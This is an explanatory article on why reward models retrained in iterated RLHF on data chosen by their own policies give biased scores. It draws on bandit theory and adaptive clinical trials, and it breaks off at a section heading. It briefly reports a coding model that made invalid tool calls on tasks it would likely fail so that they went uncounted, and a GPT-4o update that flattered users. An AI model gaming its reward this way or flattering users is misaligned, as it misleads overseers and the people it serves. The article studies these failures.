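# Statistical bias in reward models retrained on data their own policies chose

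## How a reward model comes to be trained on data chosen by its own policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

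A developer can collect comparisons only once, but many repeat the procedure in a practice known as iterated RLHF. In each round, they collect new comparisons on the latest policy's answers, refit the reward model and retrain the policy. From the second round on, the reward model learns from answers that its own earlier scores helped produce. Textbook formulas for averages, standard errors and confidence intervals mostly assume that earlier results don't affect what the investigator measures next. This assumption fails in iterated RLHF, and it is not obvious how much that harms the scores or estimates of their uncertainty.

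### From a choice to a score

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and a person who reads answers A and B picks A. The person gives no marks out of ten, because, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues explain in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), raters struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. To get from choices to scores, most systems rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference in their scores:

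P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2, the difference is 1 and the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 73%. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice, which is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the total loss over all comparisons, which is equivalent to maximum-likelihood estimation. If four people made this comparison and three picked A, their total loss would be smallest at a difference of ln 3, about 1.10, where the predicted chance of picking A is three in four. If all four picked A, a larger difference would always lower their total loss, and only limited training or the effect of other data would keep the difference from growing.

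The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so pairwise data can identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. A score of 1.2 means nothing on its own, and a claim that a reward model "overrates" an answer always means that it overrates the answer relative to another one.

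In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that if the rest of the network stays fixed, fitting that layer is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' lists of features, each 4,096 long for a model such as LLaMA 7B. The same parameters score every answer, so a comparison of answers about the sky also shifts the scores of answers about tax law that nobody has compared, usually by a little. Errors spread to other answers' scores in the same way.

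### One round, and the reason for another

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) give the procedure as an algorithm in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. It starts from a policy that has already learned from example answers. For each prompt, this policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, and the reward model learns from these comparisons. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty, β log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y for prompt x, π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting point. Wolf and colleagues replace the human judge with a gold reward model, whose scores count as the truth. It has 7 billion parameters, while the reward models under study have 70 or 160 million.

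The starting policy generated all the answers before any reward model existed, so no reward estimate has influenced the data up to this point. A statistician could treat the comparisons as an ordinary sample.

The problem arises at the end of the round, when the policy has changed. The best-known example of going back for more comparisons is from Anthropic, where Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had found that their reward models became less reliable as scores rose. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models agreed early in training, but later the one the policy had trained against gave higher scores. They also found that a reward model picked the preferred answer less often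 when both answers scored above a given threshold, and that its accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold.

They attributed the unreliability to a lack of data at high scores. An ordinary policy seldom writes excellent answers, so the reward model's training data included few human comparisons between two of them. A trained policy writes mostly high-scoring answers. According to Dong and colleagues, who took the figure from Bai and colleagues' training curves, the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting one exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. They therefore had the best available policy write the answers for the next comparisons, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, fit new reward models, trained new policies and repeated the process.

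The diagnosis was a hypothesis, and Bai and colleagues offered three explanations for the falling accuracy. Good answers are rare in the data, they may be intrinsically harder to tell apart, and two good answers have similar scores, which makes the comparison closer. Collecting more good answers makes them less rare but doesn't make close comparisons easier. Even the final reward model, fitted to all the data, was 74% accurate on held-out comparisons from the original policy but only 67% accurate on those from the retrained policies. Still, people preferred the policy produced from the mixed data to the one produced from the same amount of first-round data.

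### Where earlier estimates enter the second round

A policy most directly shapes its reward model's training data by writing the answers that raters compare. Suppose that several raters in the first round happened to prefer answers with bullet points, for reasons unrelated to the bullets. The reward model then overrates lists, and the policy learns to write them. In the second round, most pairs compare two lists, and few compare a list with plain prose, which is the comparison that would expose the mistake.

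Earlier training can also affect which answers are paired for comparison. A system can draw two answers at random from the policy, but many select them deliberately. For 52,000 of their comparisons on helpfulness, Bai and colleagues used a reward model fitted to the first batch to select among candidate answers, usually sixteen. The algorithm in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) pairs an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind attached a hundred small alternative scoring networks to their reward model. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the system sends out the pair for which the networks' predictions of the rater's choice differ most. When asked whether a comment on water intake was positive or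 negative, the policy produced "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair for which the rater's choice would provide no information. It also produced "positive" and "Neutral", the pair the rule preferred. This is a sensible way to learn more from each comparison, and it makes the choice of each comparison depend on all the earlier ones.

Prompts can be chosen independently of past estimates, as when Asghari and colleagues work through a fixed list of 200,000 in random order. In a conversation, though, the prompt for each turn includes everything said before it. Bai and colleagues had their raters continue from whichever answer they had picked, so later prompts contained the policy's own text. Reward scores can also be used to select prompts. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe social chatbots at Meta whose developers cut millions of user conversations down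 to a set that annotators can handle. In doing so, they control the difficulty of the prompts, among other things, and measure it with reward scores. A low average score was a poor measure of difficulty because long conversations scored low whether they were hard or not, and choosing prompts that way made role-play and romance four times too common. The problem arose because Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point. The team switched to the spread of scores across several answers to the same prompt.

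The decision to stop collecting data can also depend on the results. Experiments usually settle it in advance, as Wolf and colleagues do by running four rounds regardless of the results. A company has more reason to look at the results before deciding. When Meta's reward model turned out to favour English replies to people writing in Hindi, Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons to correct it. This is sensible, but it means that topics whose estimates look wrong get more data than topics whose estimates look right, even when they look right only by chance. If collection ends as soon as the estimates seem satisfactory, the stopping point also depends on chance.

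Wolf and colleagues distinguish three ways to build a training set from comparisons collected over several rounds: keeping only the latest batch, pooling all batches, and drawing a sample of constant size from all batches. A pooled set contains answers from several policies, each shaped by the data collected before it.

### Which systems work this way

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that RLHF in production is rarely a single pass and that developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The frequency varies widely. Bai and colleagues retrained about once a week for five weeks. Nie and colleagues took their chatbots, which run on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, through 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, refitting reward models as new batches of comparisons came in. Asghari and colleagues compare several schedules, including one that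 collects all the data in advance, one that retrains from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and the fastest, which updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64. A large reward model stands in for the human raters in all of their experiments. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) cites a growing number of methods that update the reward model and policy together, on the grounds that a fixed reward model worsens the mismatch with the policy's answers.

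Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a related case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Their company, Cursor, turns users' reactions to the current version of its coding assistant, Composer, into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. The paper describes no reward model fitted to comparisons, but the policy still affects its own training data. At first the developers discarded any attempt in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts didn't count against it. The developers now count those attempts as failures.

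Other projects avoid the loop. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a publicly available reward model and leaves it unchanged while the policy trains. The policy can still drift into regions where the reward model scores responses inaccurately, but no new human choices affect those scores.

### The loop in its simplest form

Statisticians have for decades studied a simpler version of this problem, called a bandit after the slot machine, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among options, or arms, with unknown average payoffs. Liu and colleagues note that many RLHF methods treat training as a bandit in which the prompt is the situation and each possible answer is an arm. Dong and colleagues trace the use of comparisons to duelling bandits, in which the learner picks two arms in each trial and sees only which one wins.

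For example, a system might answer a question either with or without sources, and each reader either approves or does not. The system tries each version once, then always uses the one with the higher approval rate so far. Suppose 60% of readers would approve of the version with sources, but its first reader does not, while the first reader of the other version does. The observed approval rate is then 0% for the version with sources, and the other version's rate will always be above zero because it has one approval, so the system never tries sources again. Its estimate of the approval rate for the version with sources stays 60 percentage points too low, however many more readers respond.

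This is adaptive sampling, which means collecting data by a rule that depends on the outcomes already seen. One unlucky run is weak evidence about the method, and the standard terms describe what happens over many runs. *Bias* is the difference between an estimator's average value over repeated data collection and the true value. An estimator is *consistent* if its estimates approach the true value as data grow without limit. A biased estimator can still be consistent. For example, even with fair sampling, a Bradley–Terry difference fitted to a handful of choices tends to be too extreme, as the case of four out of four suggests, but the excess disappears as choices accumulate. In the example with sources, the estimator is not consistent, because the total number of readers grows while the number who see the neglected version stays at one.

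*Propensity* is the probability, given the past, that an observation is chosen for collection. In the example, after the opening trials, it is 1 for one version and 0 for the other. A rule that picked a version at random a tenth of the time would raise the 0 to 0.05. When a policy draws two answers independently, the pair's propensity can be calculated from the probabilities the policy gave them. It is much harder to calculate under a rule like that of Asghari and colleagues, because it depends on the other fourteen answers that might have been drawn.

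*Coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which a confidence interval contains the true value. A 95% interval that does so only 80% of the time claims too much certainty. (Papers on RLHF often use the same word for how well a dataset represents the answers of interest, which is a different matter.)

A reward model is *misspecified* when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores for A, B and C can express all three preferences, and more data will not help. The best-fitting scores then depend on which of the three pairs appears most often in the data.

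That dependence is one reason to name the *target population*, the distribution of prompts and answer pairs for which an estimate is meant to hold. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses separate symbols for the prompts on which people make comparisons and the prompts on which the policy is trained or evaluated, and it distinguishes a change of prompts from a change of policy. One of Meta's reward models predicted 72.5% of choices correctly on its latest batch of fixed conversations and 57.2% on the next batch, so neither figure can be taken as the model's accuracy in general.

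### Statistical error and human error

In these terms, the concern about iterated RLHF splits into separate questions. Are the scores wrong on average, and if so, for which answers and in which direction? Is the stated uncertainty too small? An unbiased score can still have an interval that is far too narrow. Besides adaptive sampling, picking the answer with the highest estimate, fitting a reward model of the wrong form, and using interval formulas outside the conditions in which they hold can each produce errors. Correcting one of these errors may leave the others unchanged.

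The discussion so far takes the human choices as given, but they have faults that no sampling scheme would fix. Bai and colleagues found that their researchers agreed with the hired raters on only about 63% of comparisons, and that raters often preferred answers with broken web links. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. If people do choose flattery, a perfect random sample of their choices will yield a reward model that scores flattery highly, and a larger sample will make it more confident. For the statistical questions, the "true" score is the one that reproduces what raters would choose, even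 when they choose badly.

Plain disagreement among raters is less harmful to the fit, because Bradley–Terry probabilities can absorb it by moving closer to one half, but it can hide whether a reward model has improved. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. Measured against a single annotator's label, training on such labels raised accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2%, but on the pairs where all three agreed, the same model's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%. Experiments with a gold reward model avoid this problem by defining its scores as the truth, so any gap between those scores and the fitted ones comes from the data, the model or the training.

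## Why averages from adaptively collected data are biased, and in which direction

In the earlier example of answers with and without sources, one reader's disapproval left the version with sources permanently underrated. If that reader had approved and the other version's first reader had not, the system would have kept using sources, more readers would have responded, and the observed approval rate would have fallen from 100% towards the true 60%. The system keeps collecting data on a version it overrates, which corrects the estimate, but it stops collecting data on a version it underrates. The two kinds of error therefore don't cancel over many repetitions, and the average estimate is too low.

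Xu and colleagues described this effect informally in 2013, while estimating revenue from search advertisements, and Villar and colleagues ran into it in 2015 in simulated clinical trials. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, then proved it for a broad class of sampling rules. (They are a Stanford group, not the Meta team whose first author is also called Nie.)

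### The theorem and its two conditions

The proof concerns a fixed set of arms, each with a distribution of results that never changes. In each round, a rule picks one arm based on all the results so far and possibly some random numbers, and that arm yields one new result. The estimate for an arm is the plain average of its results. Two conditions on the rule determine the direction of the bias.

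Nie and colleagues call one condition Exploit. It compares two histories that differ only in arm 1's results, with the same number of draws but a higher average in one. If the rule picks arm 1 in the history with the lower average, it must also pick arm 1 in the other. Because the number of draws is the same in both, a rule can meet this condition and still favour arms it has rarely tried. The other condition, independence of irrelevant options, requires that when the rule passes over arm 1, its choice among the remaining arms doesn't depend on arm 1's results. Both conditions must hold for every arm.

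Under these conditions, every arm's expected average, including the best arm's, is at or below its true mean after any number of rounds fixed in advance. The expected average equals the true mean only if the arm's own results don't affect how often the rule draws it. This holds for any distribution of results with a finite mean, and with only two arms, the Exploit condition is enough by itself.

Many standard bandit algorithms meet the conditions. The greedy algorithm always draws the arm with the highest average so far. A variant called ε-greedy does the same, but picks an arm at random with a small probability ε. Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each arm's average and pick the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is drawn more often. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true mean, samples one value from each distribution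 and picks the arm with the largest value. It meets the conditions in the usual set-ups, for example with normally distributed results and normal priors.

To prove the theorem, Nie and colleagues hold fixed the random numbers and the results that all the other arms would give. By independence of irrelevant options, the other arms are then drawn in the same order whatever arm 1 does, so the number of draws arm 1 receives depends only on its own results. By Exploit, a better result can't lead to fewer draws. Suppose two runs are identical until arm 1 gives a higher result in one than in the other, and the higher result leads to more draws. Then either the run with the lower result has an average below the true mean, and more draws would raise its expected final average, or the run with the higher result has an average above the true mean, and fewer draws would raise its expected final average,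 or both. The expected average is therefore highest when arm 1 gets the same number of draws regardless of its results, in which case it equals the true mean. If the number of draws depends on those results, the expected average is below the true mean.

A policy trained on reward scores behaves roughly as Exploit requires, because answers with higher scores become more likely to appear in the next round of comparisons. The rule of Asghari and colleagues selects comparisons by disagreement among scoring networks. A higher score need not make an answer more likely to be compared under this rule, so the theorem does not determine the direction of the bias. The theorem also assumes a separate average for each answer, which a reward model does not keep. It describes the effect of adaptive sampling in isolation.

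### Three draws, worked in full

Nie and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Two arms each return 1 (yes) or 0 (no). A greedy experimenter draws once from each arm, then draws a third time from whichever arm is ahead, with ties going to arm 1. If both true means are 0.5, the first two draws have four equally likely outcomes. In the table, each expected value averages over the two possible results of the third draw.

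| First draws (arm 1, arm 2) | Third draw from | Arm 1's average | Arm 2's average | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | arm 1 (tie) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | arm 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1, 0 | arm 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1 | arm 1 (tie) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the four cases | | 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.6875 |

Each arm's average is too low by 0.0625. Arm 1's shortfall comes entirely from the cases in which arm 2 started with a 1. If arm 1 also started with a 1, it gets another draw and its average drops to an expected 0.75. If it started with a 0, it gets no further draw and its average stays at 0. When arm 2 started with a 0, arm 1 gets a second draw whatever its first result, so its average has no bias.

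The error in the last column is in the opposite direction. An experimenter who reports the larger of the two averages will report 0.6875 on average, which is 0.1875 above the true value. Both errors can occur together because the larger average belongs to arm 1 in some runs and to arm 2 in others. An arm tends to be reported in the runs where it was lucky, while its bias as a fixed arm is averaged over all runs, including those where it was unlucky and went unreported.

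For true means μ₁ and μ₂, Nie and colleagues derive the two biases exactly:

bias of arm 1 = −½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

bias of arm 2 = −½ μ₂(1 − μ₂)(1 − μ₁)

The factor μ₂ in the formula for arm 1 is the chance that arm 2 starts with a 1, which is when arm 1's luck decides whether it gets another draw. For arm 2, luck matters only if arm 1 starts with a 0, hence the factor 1 − μ₁. The better arm can have the larger bias. With true means of 0.9 and 0.8, arm 1 is too low by 0.036 and arm 2 by 0.008. (In their text, Nie and colleagues have this the wrong way round for means close to 1, but the formulas are right.)

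### An exact formula for the bias

Conditions like Exploit settle the direction of the bias but not its size. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an identity that covers both:

bias = −Cov(sample mean, number of draws) / E[number of draws]

E is the expected value, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if two quantities tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. The identity extends a formula that Bowden and Trippa published in 2017 for experiments of fixed length. It holds however the rule picks arms, provided that the expected number of draws is finite and the arm is drawn at least once.

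The derivation takes a few lines. Let N be the number of draws from an arm, S the sum of their results and μ the arm's true mean, so that the sample mean is S/N. The rule decides to draw before it sees the result, so each draw has expected value μ whatever happened earlier. Adding up the draws gives

E[S] = μ E[N]

The covariance of two quantities is the expected value of their product minus the product of their expected values. The product of S/N and N is S, so

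Cov(S/N, N) = E[S] − E[S/N] E[N] = (μ − E[S/N]) E[N]

The bias is E[S/N] − μ, and dividing both sides by −E[N] gives the identity.

In the three-draw example, arm 1 receives two draws in three of the four cases and one draw in the other, for an average of 1.75. The covariance between its sample mean and its number of draws is about 0.109. Dividing this covariance by 1.75 gives 0.0625, the figure in the table.

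The first line of the derivation also shows where the error comes from. Each draw is unbiased, but averaging the results of separate runs gives a run that ended with a single 0 as much weight as a run with two draws. If a thousand people ran the three-draw experiment, the average of their thousand separate averages for arm 1 would be close to 0.4375. If they pooled their draws from that arm instead, about 1,750 in all, the average would be close to 0.5. Someone with only one run can't pool in this way.

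The identity also gives the direction of the bias when developers collect more ratings for whichever version looks worst. A low average then goes with many draws, so the covariance is negative and the estimates are biased upwards. Versions whose ratings start too low by chance get more data, which corrects the error, while those that start too high keep their inflated averages.

### Stopping and choosing push estimates up

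The theorem of Nie and colleagues applies when the arm and the number of rounds are fixed in advance, but people often settle both after seeing results. Shin and colleagues therefore separate adaptive sampling (which arm to draw from next) from adaptive stopping (when to end the experiment) and adaptive choosing (which arm to report). They call a sampling rule optimistic if a higher result from an arm never leads to fewer draws from it. A stopping rule is optimistic if a higher result from the arm never delays the end of the experiment, and a choosing rule is optimistic if a higher result never makes the arm less likely to be reported. They prove that optimistic sampling biases the sample mean downwards when stopping and choosing don't depend on the results. Optimistic stopping alone, or optimistic choosing alone, biases it upwards.

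Suppose that an experimenter alternates between two yes/no arms and stops at the first yes from arm 1. Arm 1's average is then one divided by its number of draws. If its true mean is 0.5, its expected average is about 0.69, an overestimate of 0.19. The stopping rule causes this bias, because the order of sampling was fixed in advance. The covariance in the identity is negative because arm 1's average is higher when it has fewer draws.

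Stopping rules can bias some arms' averages upward and others downward. In one simulation, Shin and colleagues drew alternately from two arms and stopped either when arm 1 was convincingly ahead or after 200 draws. Over 10,000 repetitions, arm 1's average was too high and arm 2's was too low, both when the arms were equally good and when arm 1 was better. The stopping rule was the opposite of optimistic for arm 2, because a good result from that arm delayed the end of the experiment.

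Choosing is the most familiar of the three sources of bias. If ten arms all have a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and an experimenter draws once from each, the largest result averages about 1.5. Geneticists call this bias the winner's curse when studies report only their strongest associations. Training a policy to produce the answers with the highest reward scores involves the same kind of choice.

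We can separate the effects of adaptive sampling and adaptive choosing in the three-draw example. If the third draw always went to arm 1, both averages would be unbiased, but the larger one would still average 0.75, which is 0.25 too high because of choosing alone. Sending the third draw to the leader reduces that overestimate to 0.1875, because the extra draw often goes to an arm that has just been lucky.

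When all three kinds of adaptivity occur together, the net direction of the bias is not obvious. Shin and colleagues determine the direction for some cases using a quantity that equals one divided by an arm's number of draws if the experimenter reports that arm, and zero otherwise. The reported average is too high in expectation if raising any one of the arm's results never lowers this quantity, and too low if raising a result never increases it.

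They apply this to lil' UCB, an algorithm that Jamieson and colleagues designed in 2014 to find the best arm. It stops when one arm's draws reach a set multiple of all the other arms' draws combined, and it reports that arm. Higher results help an arm reach this point with fewer draws, so the reported arm's average is always biased upwards, whatever the number of arms or the distribution of their results. If the same algorithm instead stops after a fixed number of rounds, the average of an arm chosen beforehand is biased downwards.

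Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) add a fourth source of bias, which they call rewinding, in *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*. After the experiment ends, an analyst goes back to an earlier moment chosen using the data, such as when an arm's average was highest. A developer who reports the best score from any point in a completed training run does something similar.

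### The dispute over a title

Shin and colleagues call *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* thought-provoking but its title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". A reader may conclude from the title that averages from a bandit experiment are conservative estimates, and that an arm will do at least as well in use as it did in the data. But people usually deploy the arm that did best in the experiment, and its average may well be too high.

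The objection applies to the paper's title but not to everything in the paper. Nie and colleagues discuss the winner's curse themselves, explaining that whichever option looks best tends to have an inflated average, and that this option changes from run to run. They were also answering a different question. In their example, a scientist takes over the data from a company's clinical trial and wants to know the effect of every treatment, including those the company has dropped. That scientist should worry about underestimation, while a developer who wants to know how good the chosen answer is should worry about overestimation. Both errors can be present in the same data.

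### How large the bias is in simulations

Nie and colleagues simulated arms whose results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The true means were 1.0 and 0.75 in the two-arm simulation, and 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.38 and 0.25 in the five-arm simulation. The table shows the bias of the uncorrected averages over 1,000 trials, with ε set to 0.1 for ε-greedy.

| Arms | Total draws | Greedy | ε-greedy | lil' UCB | Thompson sampling |
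|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.26 | |
| 2 | 16 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.29 | |
| 2 | 24 | | | | −0.19 |
| 2 | 32 | | | | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1,000 | −0.20 | | | |
| 5 | 20 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.32 | |
| 5 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.27 | −0.35 | |
| 5 | 60 | | | | −0.23 |
| 5 | 80 | | | | −0.11 |
| 5 | 1,000 | −0.21 | | | |

With two arms and up to 16 draws, the bias is at least as large as the true difference between the arms, which is 0.25. Thompson sampling appears less biased, but its figures come from longer experiments, so we can't tell from the table whether the algorithm or the extra data reduced the bias. Nie and colleagues chose short experiments partly because the bias is usually largest early on, and also because biomedical researchers often can't afford long ones. They also propose corrected estimators, which bring most of the biases in the table close to zero.

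Averages that are biased downward can still be too high in some runs. Nie and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with two arms and 100 draws in each. Under the greedy algorithm, both averages were too low in 39% of trials, one was too low in 50% and neither was in 11%. Without adaptive sampling, the shares would have been 25%, 50% and 25%. Thompson sampling gave 32%, 51% and 17%, and both lil' UCB and ε-greedy gave 29%, 51% and 20%. Someone with a single dataset can't tell whether both averages are too low, only one is, or neither is.

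### When the bias fades and when it persists

More data removes the error in an arm's average only if it includes more data on that arm. Shin and colleagues show that a sample mean is consistent if the arm's number of draws grows without limit, but that growth in the *expected* number is not enough. In their counterexample, an experimenter draws once from arm 1, whose results follow a standard normal distribution. If the result is within 1.96 of zero, the experimenter keeps drawing from arm 1 forever, and otherwise switches to arm 2 forever. Arm 1's expected number of draws grows without limit, but in 5% of runs its average stays more than 1.96 from the true mean of zero. The average is therefore inconsistent, although it is unbiased because the rule treats high and low results alike.

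The greedy algorithm can abandon an arm after a few unlucky draws and never return, which is why its bias in the table is still about −0.2 after 1,000 draws. Nie and colleagues found that even the best arm's bias levels off instead of disappearing, because the algorithm abandons that arm in some runs. ε-greedy keeps drawing every arm occasionally, and all its biases are close to zero in long experiments. A policy that has almost stopped writing a certain kind of answer resembles the greedy case, since few new comparisons include such answers.

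The average is more reliable for the arm that the greedy algorithm settles on. Shin and colleagues consider an experiment that draws once from each of two identical arms, uses the results to pick one, and draws only from that arm from then on. Neither arm is sure to get more than one draw, so neither arm's average is consistent. But an analyst who reports the average of whichever arm has more data will get closer to that arm's true mean as the experiment continues, because all the draws but one come from that arm.

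UCB algorithms never abandon an arm completely, and the size of the bias they produce is now known in some detail. In UCB1, the standard version, the bonus for an arm with n draws at round t is √(2 log t / n). *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives how the bias in an arm's average changes as the total number of draws T grows, and finds that this depends on how the arm compares with the others.

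If one arm is strictly the best, it soon receives nearly all the draws whatever its latest results, and its bias becomes negligible. A worse arm's bias is roughly inversely proportional to its number of draws. This bias is small compared with the random error once the arm has many draws, but UCB1 draws a worse arm rarely, perhaps a few dozen times in the first thousand draws if its mean is half a standard deviation lower. The shortage of data is then a bigger problem than the bias.

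The bias is most persistent when several arms tie for best. Each tied arm receives a steady share of the draws, so its average should be very accurate, but the way the draws are divided between the arms depends only on luck. In *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, Chen and Lu (2025) calculate how much this division varies. By their theorem, if UCB1 makes 100,000 draws from two identical arms with normally distributed results, the number each arm receives typically differs from 50,000 by about 15,000. If a coin flip decided each draw, the typical difference would be about 160.

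For m tied arms, each with n draws and standard deviation σ, Wang and colleagues find that the bias approaches

−2(1 − 1/m)σ² / (√(2 log T) √n)

An arm's standard error, the usual measure of random error in an average, is σ/√n. With three tied arms and a standard deviation of 0.99, the formula for the bias gives about 0.36 standard errors after 1,000 draws, 0.31 after 10,000 and 0.25 after a million. The bias shrinks only slightly faster than the random error, so it never becomes negligible by comparison in an experiment of realistic size.

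Exact ties are rare, but near-ties may matter just as much. Chen and Lu treat a gap between two arms as small if it is well below √(2 log T / T), which is about 0.12 after 1,000 draws when results have a standard deviation of 1. They conjectured that the bias declines as slowly for small gaps as for exact ties, and their simulations agreed. Wang and colleagues proved the result for exact ties and conjecture that it extends to near-ties among several arms. Near-ties are probably more relevant than exact ties to a policy late in training, since most of its answers to a prompt are good and have similar true scores.

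Widening the gaps between arms can increase the bias as well as reduce it. Nie and colleagues ran lil' UCB on arms with means of 2, 1.5 and 1, then doubled and tripled the means to widen the gaps. The second-best arm's bias grew at each step. The worst arm's bias grew and then shrank, and they suggest that its mean was by then so far below the others that chance variation in its samples no longer affected how often the algorithm drew from it.

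Collecting data more evenly reduces the bias but loses reward, because more draws go to worse arms. Wang and colleagues show that within the UCB family, the bias, measured in standard errors, is inversely proportional to the bonus, while the lost reward grows with the square of the bonus. Halving the bias therefore roughly quadruples the lost reward.

These formulas don't cover Thompson sampling, because they require each arm's share of draws to approach a predictable value as the experiment goes on. *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB* (2025) cites proofs that this happens under UCB but not under Thompson sampling, unless the experimenter widens the distributions the algorithm samples from. For ordinary Thompson sampling, the direction of the bias is known, but Wang and colleagues leave its exact size as an open problem.

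## What adaptive clinical trials teach about the size and correction of the bias

Medical statisticians have dealt with these biases for longer than machine-learning researchers have. Cox pointed out in 1952 that the option to stop a test early biases the usual estimate. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (Robertson, Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues, 2021) reviews the proposed corrections and identifies 145 relevant papers.

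A clinical trial is adaptive if its later course depends on its earlier results. In one such design, response-adaptive randomisation, later patients are more likely to get the treatment that has done better so far. Iterated RLHF does something similar when a retrained policy writes more of the kinds of answers that scored well. In another design, the group sequential trial, investigators examine the results at planned points and stop if the benefit already looks convincing. A developer who stops collecting data once the scores look good does the same, but usually without planning the checks in advance.

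### Sending patients to the treatment that is ahead

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated trials that allocate patients by bandit rules. One rule gives each patient the treatment with the highest Gittins index, which combines a treatment's estimated success rate with a bonus that is larger for treatments that have been tried less.

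Suppose treatments A and B both start with an index of 0.87. The first patient gets A and does not improve, so A's index drops to 0.70. The second gets B and improves, so B's index rises to 0.91. The next two patients also get B, but neither improves, and B's index falls to 0.78 and then 0.67. The fifth patient gets A, which now has the higher index. B still has the higher estimated success rate, 40% against 33%. These estimates include one imaginary success and one imaginary failure for each treatment. A simpler rule, "current belief", uses only the estimated success rates, so under it the fifth patient would get B.

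In the main simulation, 148 patients receive either a control treatment that works for 30% of them or a new one that works for 50%. The table gives averages over 10,000 trials. Equal randomisation is unbiased, so its row shows the true rates. The Whittle index is a version of the Gittins index that accounts for the number of patients left. Power is the chance that a statistical test detects the difference between the treatments.

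| Rule | Control estimate | New treatment estimate | Difference | Patients who improve | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 59 | 81% |
| Current belief | 14.4% | 42.1% | 27.7 points | 68 | 23% |
| Whittle index | 19.8% | 48.6% | 28.8 points | 71 | 28% |
| Gittins index | 22.8% | 49.6% | 26.8 points | 70 | 36% |

The estimated success rates of both the new treatment and the control are too low under every adaptive rule, as the theorem in the previous section predicts. The control's estimate is much further off because these rules assign it only 16 to 32 patients on average, so the estimated advantage of the new treatment is 34% to 44% too large.

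This matters for reward models because only the differences between their scores are meaningful. The percentages don't apply to reward models, since a Bradley–Terry model estimates differences from direct comparisons rather than by subtracting one average from another. Still, a developer can't assume that a downward bias in each score makes the estimated differences conservative.

Rules that keep some randomness lose much less power. Thompson sampling and a UCB rule both had a power of about 80% in the same simulation, with 65 and 66 patients improving. In a trial with four treatments and 423 patients, Villar and colleagues protected the control group by giving the control to one patient in four and allocating the rest by the Gittins index. This raised power from 43% to 92.5%, while the average number of patients who improved fell from 198 to 182, still well above the 148 under equal randomisation.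 The control's average is also unbiased in this design, because the number of patients given the control no longer depends on their results. A reward-model team could similarly reserve a fixed share of comparisons for answers from a policy that never changes.

Few real trials use bandit rules. *Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2025) attributes this to lost statistical power and difficult analysis, which make regulatory approval harder. Most evidence on the size of this bias therefore comes from simulations.

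### Stopping as soon as a benefit appears

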